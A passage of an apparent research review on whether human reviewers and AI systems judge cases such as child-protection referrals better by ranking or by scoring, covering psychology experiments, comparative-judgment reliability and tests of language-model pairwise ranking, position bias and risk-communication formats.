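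In an experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, people seem to have judged the loudness of each sound by comparing it with the previous one. They had to identify eight levels of loudness, and each sound was either a pure tone or a hiss. When a hiss followed a tone or a tone followed a hiss, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, but accuracy fell. If the previous sound had merely biased an absolute judgment, reducing its influence should have made people more accurate.

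Other psychologists dispute this account. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) reported that people became more accurate after large jumps between items, which the model did not appear to predict. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement if researchers estimate its settings from individual answers, although it underestimates how large the improvement is.

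Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, directly tested whether people judge each item by comparing it with the previous one. They showed people one line at a time and asked how many steps it was from the previous line. People did this poorly, and their pattern of errors differed from the pattern when they named lines. The errors were more like those in naming when people matched a line to one of eight on the screen. Guest and colleagues conclude that people probably compare each item with remembered examples. In both accounts, people judge by comparison, either with the last item or with a stored set. An experienced reviewer may have such a set. However, the volunteers in most of these experiments learned the right answer after every item, while a reviewer may wait months to learn how a referral turned out, if she ever does.

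### A number seen alone

A person can read a number correctly and still not know whether it is good or bad. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call a quality hard to evaluate when people lack the information, such as the average or the range, to make that judgment. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential on a scale from 0 to 10, using her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score. Some learned nothing else about the exam, some learned that the average was 1,250, and some learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

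| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without context, the students rated the worst possible score almost as highly as the best. When they knew the average, they separated scores above it from scores below it but did not reliably distinguish 1,300 from 1,400. Only the students who knew the range distinguished all four scores.

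When options differ in two ways, people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language; the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with good grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. They knew what the grades meant, but could tell that 70 programs was a lot only by comparing it with 10. The overall reversal was clear, though the preference for experience among students who saw both candidates was weak by itself (*p* = 0.1).

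In a stronger test described by Hsee and colleagues, 202 students priced two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw only one player offered more for the one that held more discs, an average of $256 against $212, while those who saw both offered more for the one with better sound. When other students were told only one more thing, that distortion usually ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, the reversal disappeared. Even those who saw a single player now offered more for better sound, $222 against $177, so the added information had much the same effect as seeing a second player.

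This predicts that reviewers shown a lone probability will respond too little to differences that matter. A reviewer who sees "6%" knows that percentages run from 0 to 100, but that range may mislead her if few referrals exceed 30%. Hsee and colleagues argue that a given difference seems smaller when the range is wider. Referrals at 3% and 12% might then both look safe, although the second is four times as likely to be a problem. The reviewer might instead be swayed by something easier to evaluate, such as a missing school report. Giving her the base rate should help her separate above-average from below-average cases, and the usual range of scores should help her make finer distinctions.

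The choice of range matters, however. On the quiet Tuesday in the ten-case example, the probabilities ran from 1% to 4%. A reviewer who saw that day's range would probably find the 4% referral alarming, though it was below the 5% threshold and so not worth opening. A range from a year of referrals would avoid this.

Later evidence supports the main effect better than the explanation for it. In related experiments, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one option at a time valued 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes a replication of three of these experiments with 403 people. When people saw one option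 at a time, they preferred the smaller one in all three experiments, by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations (0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original). But the preference for the larger option in side-by-side judgments shrank from 0.92 to 0.33 in one experiment and from 0.37 to 0.09 in another. The speaker suggests that the proposed mechanism may be wrong. If so, adding context to a probability might help less than the CD player example suggests.

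Seeing options together doesn't guarantee a better decision. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that preference reversals between separate and joint evaluation don't show whether either way of judging is reliable. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the options, which may not be what matters. For example, if two referrals differ mainly in the number of earlier reports, a reviewer may give that number too much weight.

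### Comparative judgment in marking

Education researchers have turned Thurstone's idea into a method called comparative judgment. Assessors see two pieces of work at a time and decide only which is better. Researchers convert these decisions into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, a piece with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)), so a piece that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Like a rater's rankings, these choices do not depend on how lenient the assessor is, as Whitehouse and Pollitt point out in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012).

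Researchers check the results by estimating reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences and not error. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, is

(*SD*² − *MSE*)/*SD*²,

where *SD*² is the variance of the scores and *MSE* is their average squared standard error. With a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.8, reliability is 0.8. Another method splits the assessors at random into two groups, computes a separate set of scores from each, and correlates the two sets. It is easier to interpret but gives figures that are too low, because each set of scores uses only half of the decisions.

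Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets from a range of disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also found that scale separation reliability can be used as a substitute for measuring agreement between groups of assessors, but they recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. An earlier analysis of 49 educational assessments, which they cite, found that a reliability of 0.7 required 10 to 14 comparisons per item and 0.9 required 26 to 37.

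If each of 40 referrals appears in ten comparisons, assessors have to make 200 decisions, since every comparison covers two referrals. Based on the earlier analysis, a reliability of 0.9 would take between 520 and 740 decisions, out of 780 possible pairs. Few teams with limited review capacity could make that many decisions for each batch, but such teams might do it once to rank a set of reference cases.

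To reduce the work, some systems choose each new pair based on the results so far, typically matching items that seem close in quality. Advocates of this adaptive method reported very high reliability. Tom Bramley's simulations, summarised in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, showed that the method can produce values above 0.8 from random data, in which no item is better than any other. In such data, some essays win their early comparisons by luck. The system then pairs them mostly with other early winners, so they are seldom compared with the early losers, which would beat them half the time and bring the scores back together. The scores spread out, *SD*² grows, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. If the variance in the example above doubled from 4 to 8 while the error stayed the same, reliability would appear to rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

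Vitello and Bramley (2017) used real data to compare adaptive and non-adaptive pairing in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. According to Kinnear and colleagues, evidence that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient has led many researchers to avoid it.

Even an honestly reported reliability figure measures consistency, not accuracy. If all assessors find fluently written referrals more alarming than clumsy ones, they will agree closely but may still put the wrong families first. Unlike essays, referrals sometimes have a later outcome that would expose such an error.

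### The influence of the previous case

Reviewers who work through a queue may let one case affect the next without meaning to. In their 2016 paper *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue looked for this effect among US asylum judges, loan officers in an experiment in India, and baseball umpires. In each setting, the order of the cases had little to do with their merits, so a decision should not have depended on the one before.

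Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. By the paper's estimate, about 2% of asylum decisions would have been different in another order. The same was true of up to 9% of decisions by loan officers whose pay did not depend on accuracy, and stronger incentives reduced the effect. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, and 3.5 points less likely when the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone. Cameras had recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could tell that umpires were judging the same location differently.

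Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation for these results. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after two approvals they expect a case that deserves rejection. The results also resemble contrast, in which a strong case makes the next one seem weaker, and the researchers could not completely rule it out. The distinction matters for case review because contrast would be a drawback of comparing cases, while the gambler's fallacy could arise even if a reviewer remembered only the decision on the previous file.

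### When problems become rare

The mix of cases can also shift a reviewer's standards over a longer period. In the 2018 paper *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to stay consistent. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

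If a child-protection team's referrals became less serious, the team might, by the same process, start to treat milder ones as urgent. Robert Wilson argued in a 2018 response, *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*, that the ordinary influence of recent items and answers could produce this shift. If so, the shift may be the same sequence effect that appears when people identify tones, accumulated over hundreds of judgments.

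Research on visual search has found the opposite problem. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of these misses were slips made by people who had got used to pressing "no" quickly. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues then found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem with harder images that resembled X-rays of luggage. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of cancers when the test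 cases were mixed into their normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the cases had cancer.

So rarity made people see too many blue dots and too few tools. Feedback may explain part of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Wanyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues had people classify coloured items, either with or without being told the right answer each time. People became more reluctant to report a rare target when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, since radiologists in a screening clinic seldom learn at once whether they were right. But radiologists have to find a cancer before they can judge it, whereas a dot is in plain view. A reviewer reading long files has to both search and judge, so it is hard to predict which way her standards would shift.

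### When a machine makes the comparison

People often judge by comparison even when nobody asks them to. Comparing removes some errors, such as differences in leniency, but adds others. In all of this research, however, the people making the comparisons had seen the cases. A reviewer who reads "third most worrying of 40" is relying on a comparison the AI made, and she usually opens one file and judges it alone. The effect of her mood therefore can't cancel out as it could if she compared two files herself. Any errors in the ranking are the AI's, so reliability figures for human assessors do not show how far she should trust its order.

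The rank might still influence the reviewer strongly, because "third of 40" sounds serious without further context, while "6%" does not. If Hsee's account is right, reviewers will respond more readily to the rank, including in weeks when none of the 40 referrals is a problem. This could reduce under-reliance in weeks with problem referrals but increase over-reliance in weeks without them. The experiments on students and CD players cannot show which effect is larger, because the numbers were accurate and participants did not have to decide whether to believe the source.

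Sorting a queue also changes the order in which people see the cases. In the earlier example of 40 referrals with a base rate of 10%, about 28% of the ten highest-ranked are problems, compared with 4% of the rest. A reviewer who works down the list therefore sees fewer problems as she goes. Wolfe's results suggest that she may then miss more of them, while Levari's suggest that she may instead become too quick to judge a case a problem. Trials that change the order in which radiologists read mammograms can test such effects directly, and experiments with formats such as the Static-99R percentiles can show how people respond to comparisons made for them.

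## Whether AI systems rank cases better than they score them

An AI assistant can rank cases by scoring each one separately and sorting the scores, or by comparing cases two at a time and combining the answers. People often find comparing easier than scoring, so researchers have tested whether the same is true of language models. A team can show reviewers ranks or probabilities with either method, because scores can be sorted into ranks and a calibration curve can turn comparison results into probabilities. The tests of language models involved no reviewers, so they measured how accurate an AI's order or scores are, but not whether an AI score helps people decide, or whether a rank helps them more than a probability.

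### From pairwise answers to scores

The first step is to choose the pairs. An AI can compare all 780 pairs in a batch of 40 referrals overnight. A referral that arrives the next day adds only 40 more, because the AI can reuse its earlier answers. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cases, so large batches need a shortcut. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing only some of the pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the answers.

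For each chosen pair, the AI answers a question such as "Which referral is more worrying?" The Bradley-Terry model then gives each case a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B).

Education researchers use this formula for exam scripts, where *s* is *e* raised to the power of the script's score. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the AI's actual answers most probable.

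Suppose the AI compares each pair of three referrals 15 times. It picks A over B 10 times, B over C 10 times and A over C 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 10/15, and 4/(4 + 1) equals 12/15. If the AI had never compared A with C, the strengths fitted to the other two pairs would still predict that A wins 80% of the time, so comparing only some of the pairs can be enough. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well, since comparisons alone do not determine the overall level.

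Elo rating, a system from chess, updates the scores after every comparison. If A has rating *R*_A and B has rating *R*_B, A's expected result is

*E*_A = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A's rating then changes by *K*(*S*_A − *E*_A), where *S*_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 32. Suppose A, B and C all start at 1,000. A beats B, so A gains 16 points and B loses 16. B then beats C and gains 16.7, slightly more because B is now rated lower than C. Finally, A beats C and gains 14.5, less than before because A is rated higher than C. The ratings end at about 1,030, 1,001 and 969.

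The order of the answers affects Elo scores but not Bradley-Terry scores, because Bradley-Terry uses all the answers at once. If the AI had compared A with C first and B with C last, A's Elo score would have been almost a point higher with the same three wins.

### Comparing confidence across questions

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, used this method to measure how confident language models are in their own answers. They tested five models on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets, covering subjects such as medicine, law, physics and common sense. Each model first answered every question, then saw pairs of questions with its own answers and chose the answer it was more confident was correct. The researchers turned these choices into scores with Elo, Bradley-Terry or TrueSkill, which is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain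 each rating is.

The result was compared with two kinds of absolute confidence. In direct prompting, the model gives its answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. In self-consistency prompting, it answers the same question up to 15 times, and a formula combines the answers and stated confidences.

The main measure was selective-classification AUC, the average accuracy as the model answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. This differs from the AUC used for discrimination. Suppose a model ranks four answers from most to least confident and only the third is wrong. Its accuracy is 100% on the first answer and on the first two, 67% on the first three and 75% on all four, for an average of about 85%. If the wrong answer had been ranked last, the average would be about 94%.

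| Model | Gain over direct confidence (points) | Gain over self-consistency (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Comparison helped partly because the directly stated confidences were coarse. In earlier work that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions, so those questions could not be ranked against each other. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the small gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its better absolute judgments. The reported gains are slightly overstated because they use the best of three scoring methods for each model, although the methods differed little. On commonsense questions, self-consistency often did better than comparison.

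With Llama, the advantage of comparisons over self-consistency grew from 2.2 points at five comparisons per question to 4.9 at fifteen, but with GPT-4o it stopped growing at ten. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing slightly lowered its result, from 87.2% to 86.8%. When it had to judge which question was harder without seeing its own answers, the result fell to 81.9%, below the 84% for direct confidence. GPT-4o's comparisons therefore relied on more than how hard the questions looked.

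These models are now old, and the study is about confidence in an answer, not concern about a case. If a model classed a referral as ordinary with high confidence, a list sorted by confidence would put that referral near the top. The measure also depends only on the order of the scores. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, so a model's least confident answer would score 0 even if every answer was right.

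Stated confidence is still hard to interpret in newer models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than whether the answer was correct. The pattern also held in four reasoning models. A reviewer who reads "94% confident" may therefore learn more about whether the AI will stick to its answer than about whether the answer is right. This is a reason to check stated confidence against outcomes, but it does not show that asking the AI to compare cases would work better.

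### Order and level

A ranking method can look better than a scoring method only because its scores sit in a more convenient part of the scale. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested for this using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In their main test, GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers. It scored each paper from 1 to 10 and, in a separate run, compared papers in pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper. They computed Elo ratings from the comparisons and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10. They judged both methods against the human reviewers' average score, counting 6 or more as acceptance.

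Direct scores and Elo ratings ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.422 and 0.410, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. But at a cut-off of 6, the direct scores flagged only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo flagged 66.4%. The direct scores were too high and too close together, with 97% of them between 6 and 8. GPT-4o-mini gave a 7 to one paper that all three human reviewers had scored 1.

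Huang and Zhou separated how each method ranked papers from how high it scored them by moving its cut-off until it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. They ran both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and measured agreement on the 8,655 that authors had not withdrawn, 59.5% of which scored below 6. Kappa, their measure of agreement, is 0 when two sets of decisions agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

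| Measure | Direct scores | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 232 papers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Below-threshold papers flagged at a cut-off of 6, 232 papers | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Kappa at a cut-off of 6, 8,655 papers | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Kappa when each method rejects 59.5%, 8,655 papers | 0.112 | 0.079 |

Direct scoring did better than Elo once its cut-off was raised from 6 to 7.67, which suggests that comparison had corrected the level of the scores without improving their order. Part of that correction came from stretching the ratings to fit the scale, which always gives the worst paper a 1 and the best a 10, and so tends to move the average paper nearer the middle. This would happen even if every paper in the batch were excellent. Scaled this way, the 4% referral on the quiet Tuesday in the ten-case example would have scored 10.

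Direct scoring also needed fewer calls to the model, three per paper against 12.5 for Elo. On the smaller set, the researchers gave both methods five calls per paper. Averaging five direct scores raised the rank correlation to 0.482, above Elo's 0.410. Averaging did not make the level of the scores more accurate, since kappa at a cut-off of 6 stayed near 0.05.

Using comparisons to break ties gave no clear benefit at the top of the list, where a team with limited capacity would need it. GPT-4o-mini gave its highest score to 87 of the 232 papers, so a team with time for 20 could not tell from the scores which ones to pick. If the team had drawn 20 of the 87 at random, on average 61% would have been papers that reviewers scored 6 or more. Among Elo's top 20, the share was 55%, though with so few papers the difference means little.

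Neither method was good enough to decide anything alone. A single human reviewer agreed with the average of the others at a kappa of 0.341, and rejecting every paper would have matched the human scores more often than either method did. The results also varied with the model and the standard they were compared against. With the open model gpt-oss-120B, direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.194 and Elo had one of 0.035; with Llama 3.3 70B, both were close to zero. Among 126 papers with citation data, Elo predicted citations somewhat better than direct scores did (0.308 against 0.238).

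The researchers could match the cut-offs because they knew the true share of rejections. A child-protection team would have to estimate the base rate or fit a calibration curve to past outcomes. If it can do that, it doesn't need to switch to comparisons just because a model's scores are all too high. The two studies disagree on whether comparisons give a better order, perhaps because they used different tasks and models. Shrivastava and colleagues also gave comparison and self-consistency the same number of calls, and comparison did better with four of their five models.

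### Tests on patients, messages and households

Staff in many US emergency departments give each arriving patient a level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (nonurgent) on the Emergency Severity Index. In an early test on real case files, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 pairs of patients with different levels from 251,401 visits to a San Francisco hospital. GPT-4 read the history from each patient's notes and chose the more acute patient in each pair. Its choices agreed with the staff's levels in 89% of pairs. On a subsample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the staff's levels in 88%, and a doctor in training who read the same histories agreed in 86%.

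The 89% overstates how well the model would sort patients in a waiting room. The sample contained equal numbers of pairs from all ten combinations of levels, including easy ones such as immediate against nonurgent. When Williams and colleagues weighted the combinations by how often they occurred, accuracy fell to 83%. Accuracy for neighbouring levels ranged from 68% to 86%. The researchers left out pairs at the same level and did not let GPT-4 answer "neither". The doctors' notes may also have contained information that staff did not have when they assigned the levels.

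GPT-4 overestimated urgency when it had to assign the levels itself. In *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024) gave it the records of 100 consecutive patients. Its median level was 2, which is more urgent than the median of 3 from experienced nurses and doctors. The two emergency studies are consistent with models ranking patients reasonably well but assigning levels poorly, although they used different patients and neither tested both methods.

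Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) compared scoring with ranking in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, using messages that patients send to their doctors. They sorted inboxes of about 30 messages from three sources: an online medical forum, clinicians who wrote realistic examples, and a large US hospital. A model either assigned each message to one of six urgency levels or compared every pair of messages and ranked them by how many comparisons each won. The performance measure was higher when urgent messages were nearer the top.

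Results were mixed for models without special training. On the hospital inbox, the medical model MedGemma scored 0.64 with levels and 0.70 with pairs, but the general model Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 with levels and 0.42 with pairs. Across the three sources, pairs scored higher than levels in six of nine tests that focused on the ten messages at each end of the list. After the researchers trained models for the task, pairs scored higher in four of five, including the hospital inbox, where MedGemma scored 0.66 with levels and 0.75 with pairs.

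The absolute method was at a disadvantage because it had only six levels, so an inbox of 30 messages had to contain many ties. A probability or a finer score might have narrowed the gap. For the forum and hospital messages, the standard was also indirect, because a language model inferred each message's urgency from the clinician's reply.

Results for homelessness services were worse. According to *Street-Level AI* (2025), language models' rankings of households had little or even negative correlation with official scores, and were less predictive of the services households received. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that official scoring tools have problems too, including racial bias and weak predictive validity. Low agreement with those tools therefore does not prove that the models put the wrong households first, but it gives no reason to trust their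 rankings either.

### Verdicts that change

A model that has to choose between two cases will do so even when they hardly differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own most common verdict, and on one reasoning task 56% did. The models also scored the answers separately from 1 to 10, and the average gaps between paired answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on a typical batch of referrals should change less often. The order of the two answers also varied between repetitions, which may have caused some of the changes.

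The separate scores were also unstable. About 45% of their variation came from differences between repeated ratings of the same answer, so using scores instead of comparisons would not avoid the noise.

Repeated votes help, but each added vote helps less. A single vote matched the majority of 50 votes 87% of the time. Three votes raised the match rate to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. On the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Voting cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

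A split vote can show how close two cases are, as in Thurstone's model. If an AI picks referral A over B in 8 of 15 comparisons, a majority vote records only a win for A, while a Bradley-Terry model gives the two nearly equal strengths. Setting the AI models to their least random mode cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% and 7.9%, but if a model always gives the same verdict on a pair, its votes don't show how close the two cases are.

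The order in which a model reads two cases can change which one it chooses. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two web passages better answered a search query, then swapped the passages and asked again. Swapping reversed the choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. The researchers counted these reversals as ties. In about three quarters of them, the model had put more than 95% probability on its choice both times, so a reviewer who saw either verdict alone would have thought the model was confident. But when a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, so asking twice identified many of the unreliable verdicts.

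*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the answers from both orders to decide when the AI should abstain. Suppose the AI puts a 97% probability on referral A being more worrying when A comes first, but only 7% when A comes second. The average is 52%, which is close to even, so the AI should abstain. If the two figures were 97% and 91%, the average would be 94%, and the verdict would be worth keeping.

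The method sets the cut-off for keeping a verdict using pairs that people have already judged. If the team will accept errors in 10% of the verdicts it keeps, each correct verdict that passes the cut-off counts as −0.1 and each wrong one as +0.9. The method chooses the most permissive cut-off at which the total is −1 or lower. For example, if 200 of the judged pairs pass, at most 19 may be wrong. In tests at this 10% limit, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the kept verdicts were wrong.

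The guarantee holds only if new pairs resemble the ones that people judged, so a change in the kinds of referrals could invalidate it. It covers individual verdicts, not the final ranking. A team still has to decide how to handle pairs on which the AI abstains. It can leave them out of a Bradley-Terry model or count them as ties in Elo, which gives each case half a win.

### Circular choices

Pairwise judgments can also contradict one another. An AI might find referral A more worrying than B, B more worrying than C, and C more worrying than A. No ranking can agree with all three judgments. With one comparison per pair, Bradley-Terry would give the three referrals equal strengths. Elo, processing the comparisons in that order, would rate A about two points below B and C, only because A's win came first.

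Pokharel and colleagues measured how often this happens with the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*_max,

where *T* is the number of circular triples and *T*_max is the largest number possible. If *w*ᵢ is the number of comparisons that case *i* wins, and the AI has compared every pair among *n* cases once, then

*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)/2.

Suppose among four referrals A beats all the others, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The wins are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so *T*, the number of circular triples, is 4 − 3 = 1. The maximum for four cases is 2, so ζ is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. An AI that answered at random would make about a quarter of all triples circular, and in a large batch its ζ would be close to 0.

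Researchers tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of records, covering single adults, families and young people seeking housing in St. Louis, and emergency patients. A model that made few circular choices (ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A) did not necessarily produce a stable ranking. Llama 3 made the fewest circular choices in all four sets, but Qwen2.5 gave the most similar rankings from run to run, even though it made the most circular choices in three of them.

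The share of circular triples stayed about the same as the researchers added cases. They take this as evidence that the models do not behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because in their simulation of that model the share shrinks as the batch grows. But each new case in the simulation extends the range of seriousness, so most pairs are far apart and easy to judge. Real referrals from the same population mostly fall within the existing range, so the share would stay constant even if an AI erred only on close pairs.

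A constant share makes a small test possible. A team can have the AI compare every pair among 30 typical cases (435 comparisons) and calculate ζ before using the AI on a larger batch. If ζ is low, more comparisons will not make the AI's choices consistent, and the team should try a different model or question. If ζ is high but the ranking still changes between runs, more comparisons should help, though neither ζ nor agreement between runs measures accuracy.

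Most of the models in these tests were small, and all were well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may give contradictory answers less often. A team can check its own system by repeating some comparisons, swapping the order in which the two cases appear, and counting how often the system ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Scores that depend on the other cases in the prompt

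An AI can also score several cases at once, which is quicker than comparing every pair. The other cases in the batch can influence each score, even though the scores look absolute. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score papers in groups of five. When they accidentally grouped papers of similar quality, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.155. With random groups, it was between 0.278 and 0.343.

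The score an AI gives a paper can depend heavily on the other papers in the group. GPT-4o-mini gave the paper that all three human reviewers had scored 1 a 7 when it read the paper alone, and again when the other four papers were almost as bad. In three random groups, it gave the same paper 5, 4 and 5. Papers listed earlier in the prompt also tended to get higher scores, even when the order was random. If an AI scores 40 referrals in one prompt, a referral scored "6%" might therefore have been scored 4% or 10% alongside different referrals, and a reviewer has no way to tell.

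Showing the model past cases with known scores did not solve the problem. Huang and Zhou gave it the three most similar papers from the previous year's conference, with their review scores. The new scores were even higher than direct scores, by about 0.4 points on average, and ordered the papers slightly less well. The researchers mainly blame their choice of reference papers, few of which had scored below 3 and none above 8. They did not test ranking reference cases alongside the new ones.

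Unexpectedly, the group scores were better than direct scores or Elo at predicting how often other researchers later cited a paper, even after the researchers accounted for the human scores. They treat this as an idea to test because they had only 126 papers from one conference. A team that needs probabilities it can compare from week to week should still have the AI assess each referral in a separate prompt. If the team scores referrals together to save time, it should shuffle them into several different groups and average the results.

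## Experiments on how people respond to risk formats and AI confidence

A reviewer's decision depends partly on how she interprets the rank or probability an AI gives a case. Some relevant experiments describe the same risk as a label, a ratio or a percentage, usually to jurors or patients and without any AI. None of those found for this report compares a rank within a batch with a probability. Other experiments show people an AI's answer with or without a statement of its confidence, mostly to test whether the statement helps.

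### One offender described in three ways

The closest direct comparison is a 2014 study by Jorge Varela, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises it. The researchers gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a tutorial on Static-99R, the reoffending scale, and a description of a man and his sexual offences. The man's score was either 1 or 6, and each person read about the score in only one format.

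| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | Low risk | High risk |
| Ratio to the typical sexual offender's rate | Three quarters | 2.91 times |
| Rearrest rate within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

Only people who read a label rated the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer. The ratios changed the ratings slightly and the rates barely changed them, although the high scorer's rate was more than three times the low scorer's. Almost 80% of those who had just read that the man's rate was three quarters of the typical rate still judged him more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

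This does not show that the label led to more accurate judgments. Earlier research found that 75% to 80% of laypeople expect sexual offenders to reoffend, while the measured rate is about 11.5%. In this study, 95% of participants predicted a new offence within five years, whatever they had read. A sensible reader with that expectation might have lowered her estimate on learning that the rate for a "high" score was 31.2%, whereas the label gave her no number that could contradict her expectation.

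The participants also judged a single invented case and made no decision about it. A social worker who has read hundreds of referrals knows roughly what a typical one looks like, but these jurors had no such experience. The ratio is a relative report, but it compares the man with an offender the jurors had to imagine. People may understand "third most worrying of 40" better, because it refers to cases the reviewer can open.

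Later experiments do not settle how much the format matters. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* (2023) adapted the study, using updated figures and 166 people from the general population. The score affected the ratings, but the format did not, either alone or in combination with the score. Participants' personalities and attitudes mattered more, and adding them to the analysis raised the share of variation in ratings explained from 9% to 34%. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of format because so few people were split among several versions of the text.

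In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019), Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues asked 155 former jurors about a hypothetical defendant. Those who read only that he was at "medium risk", or only which interventions he needed, severely overestimated his chance of violence. Jurors gave lower estimates when the testimony included an absolute rate. Explaining the numbers with base-rate examples and pictures made no further difference. Their decisions about sentencing and release did not differ between formats, so correcting people's beliefs about risk may not change their decisions.

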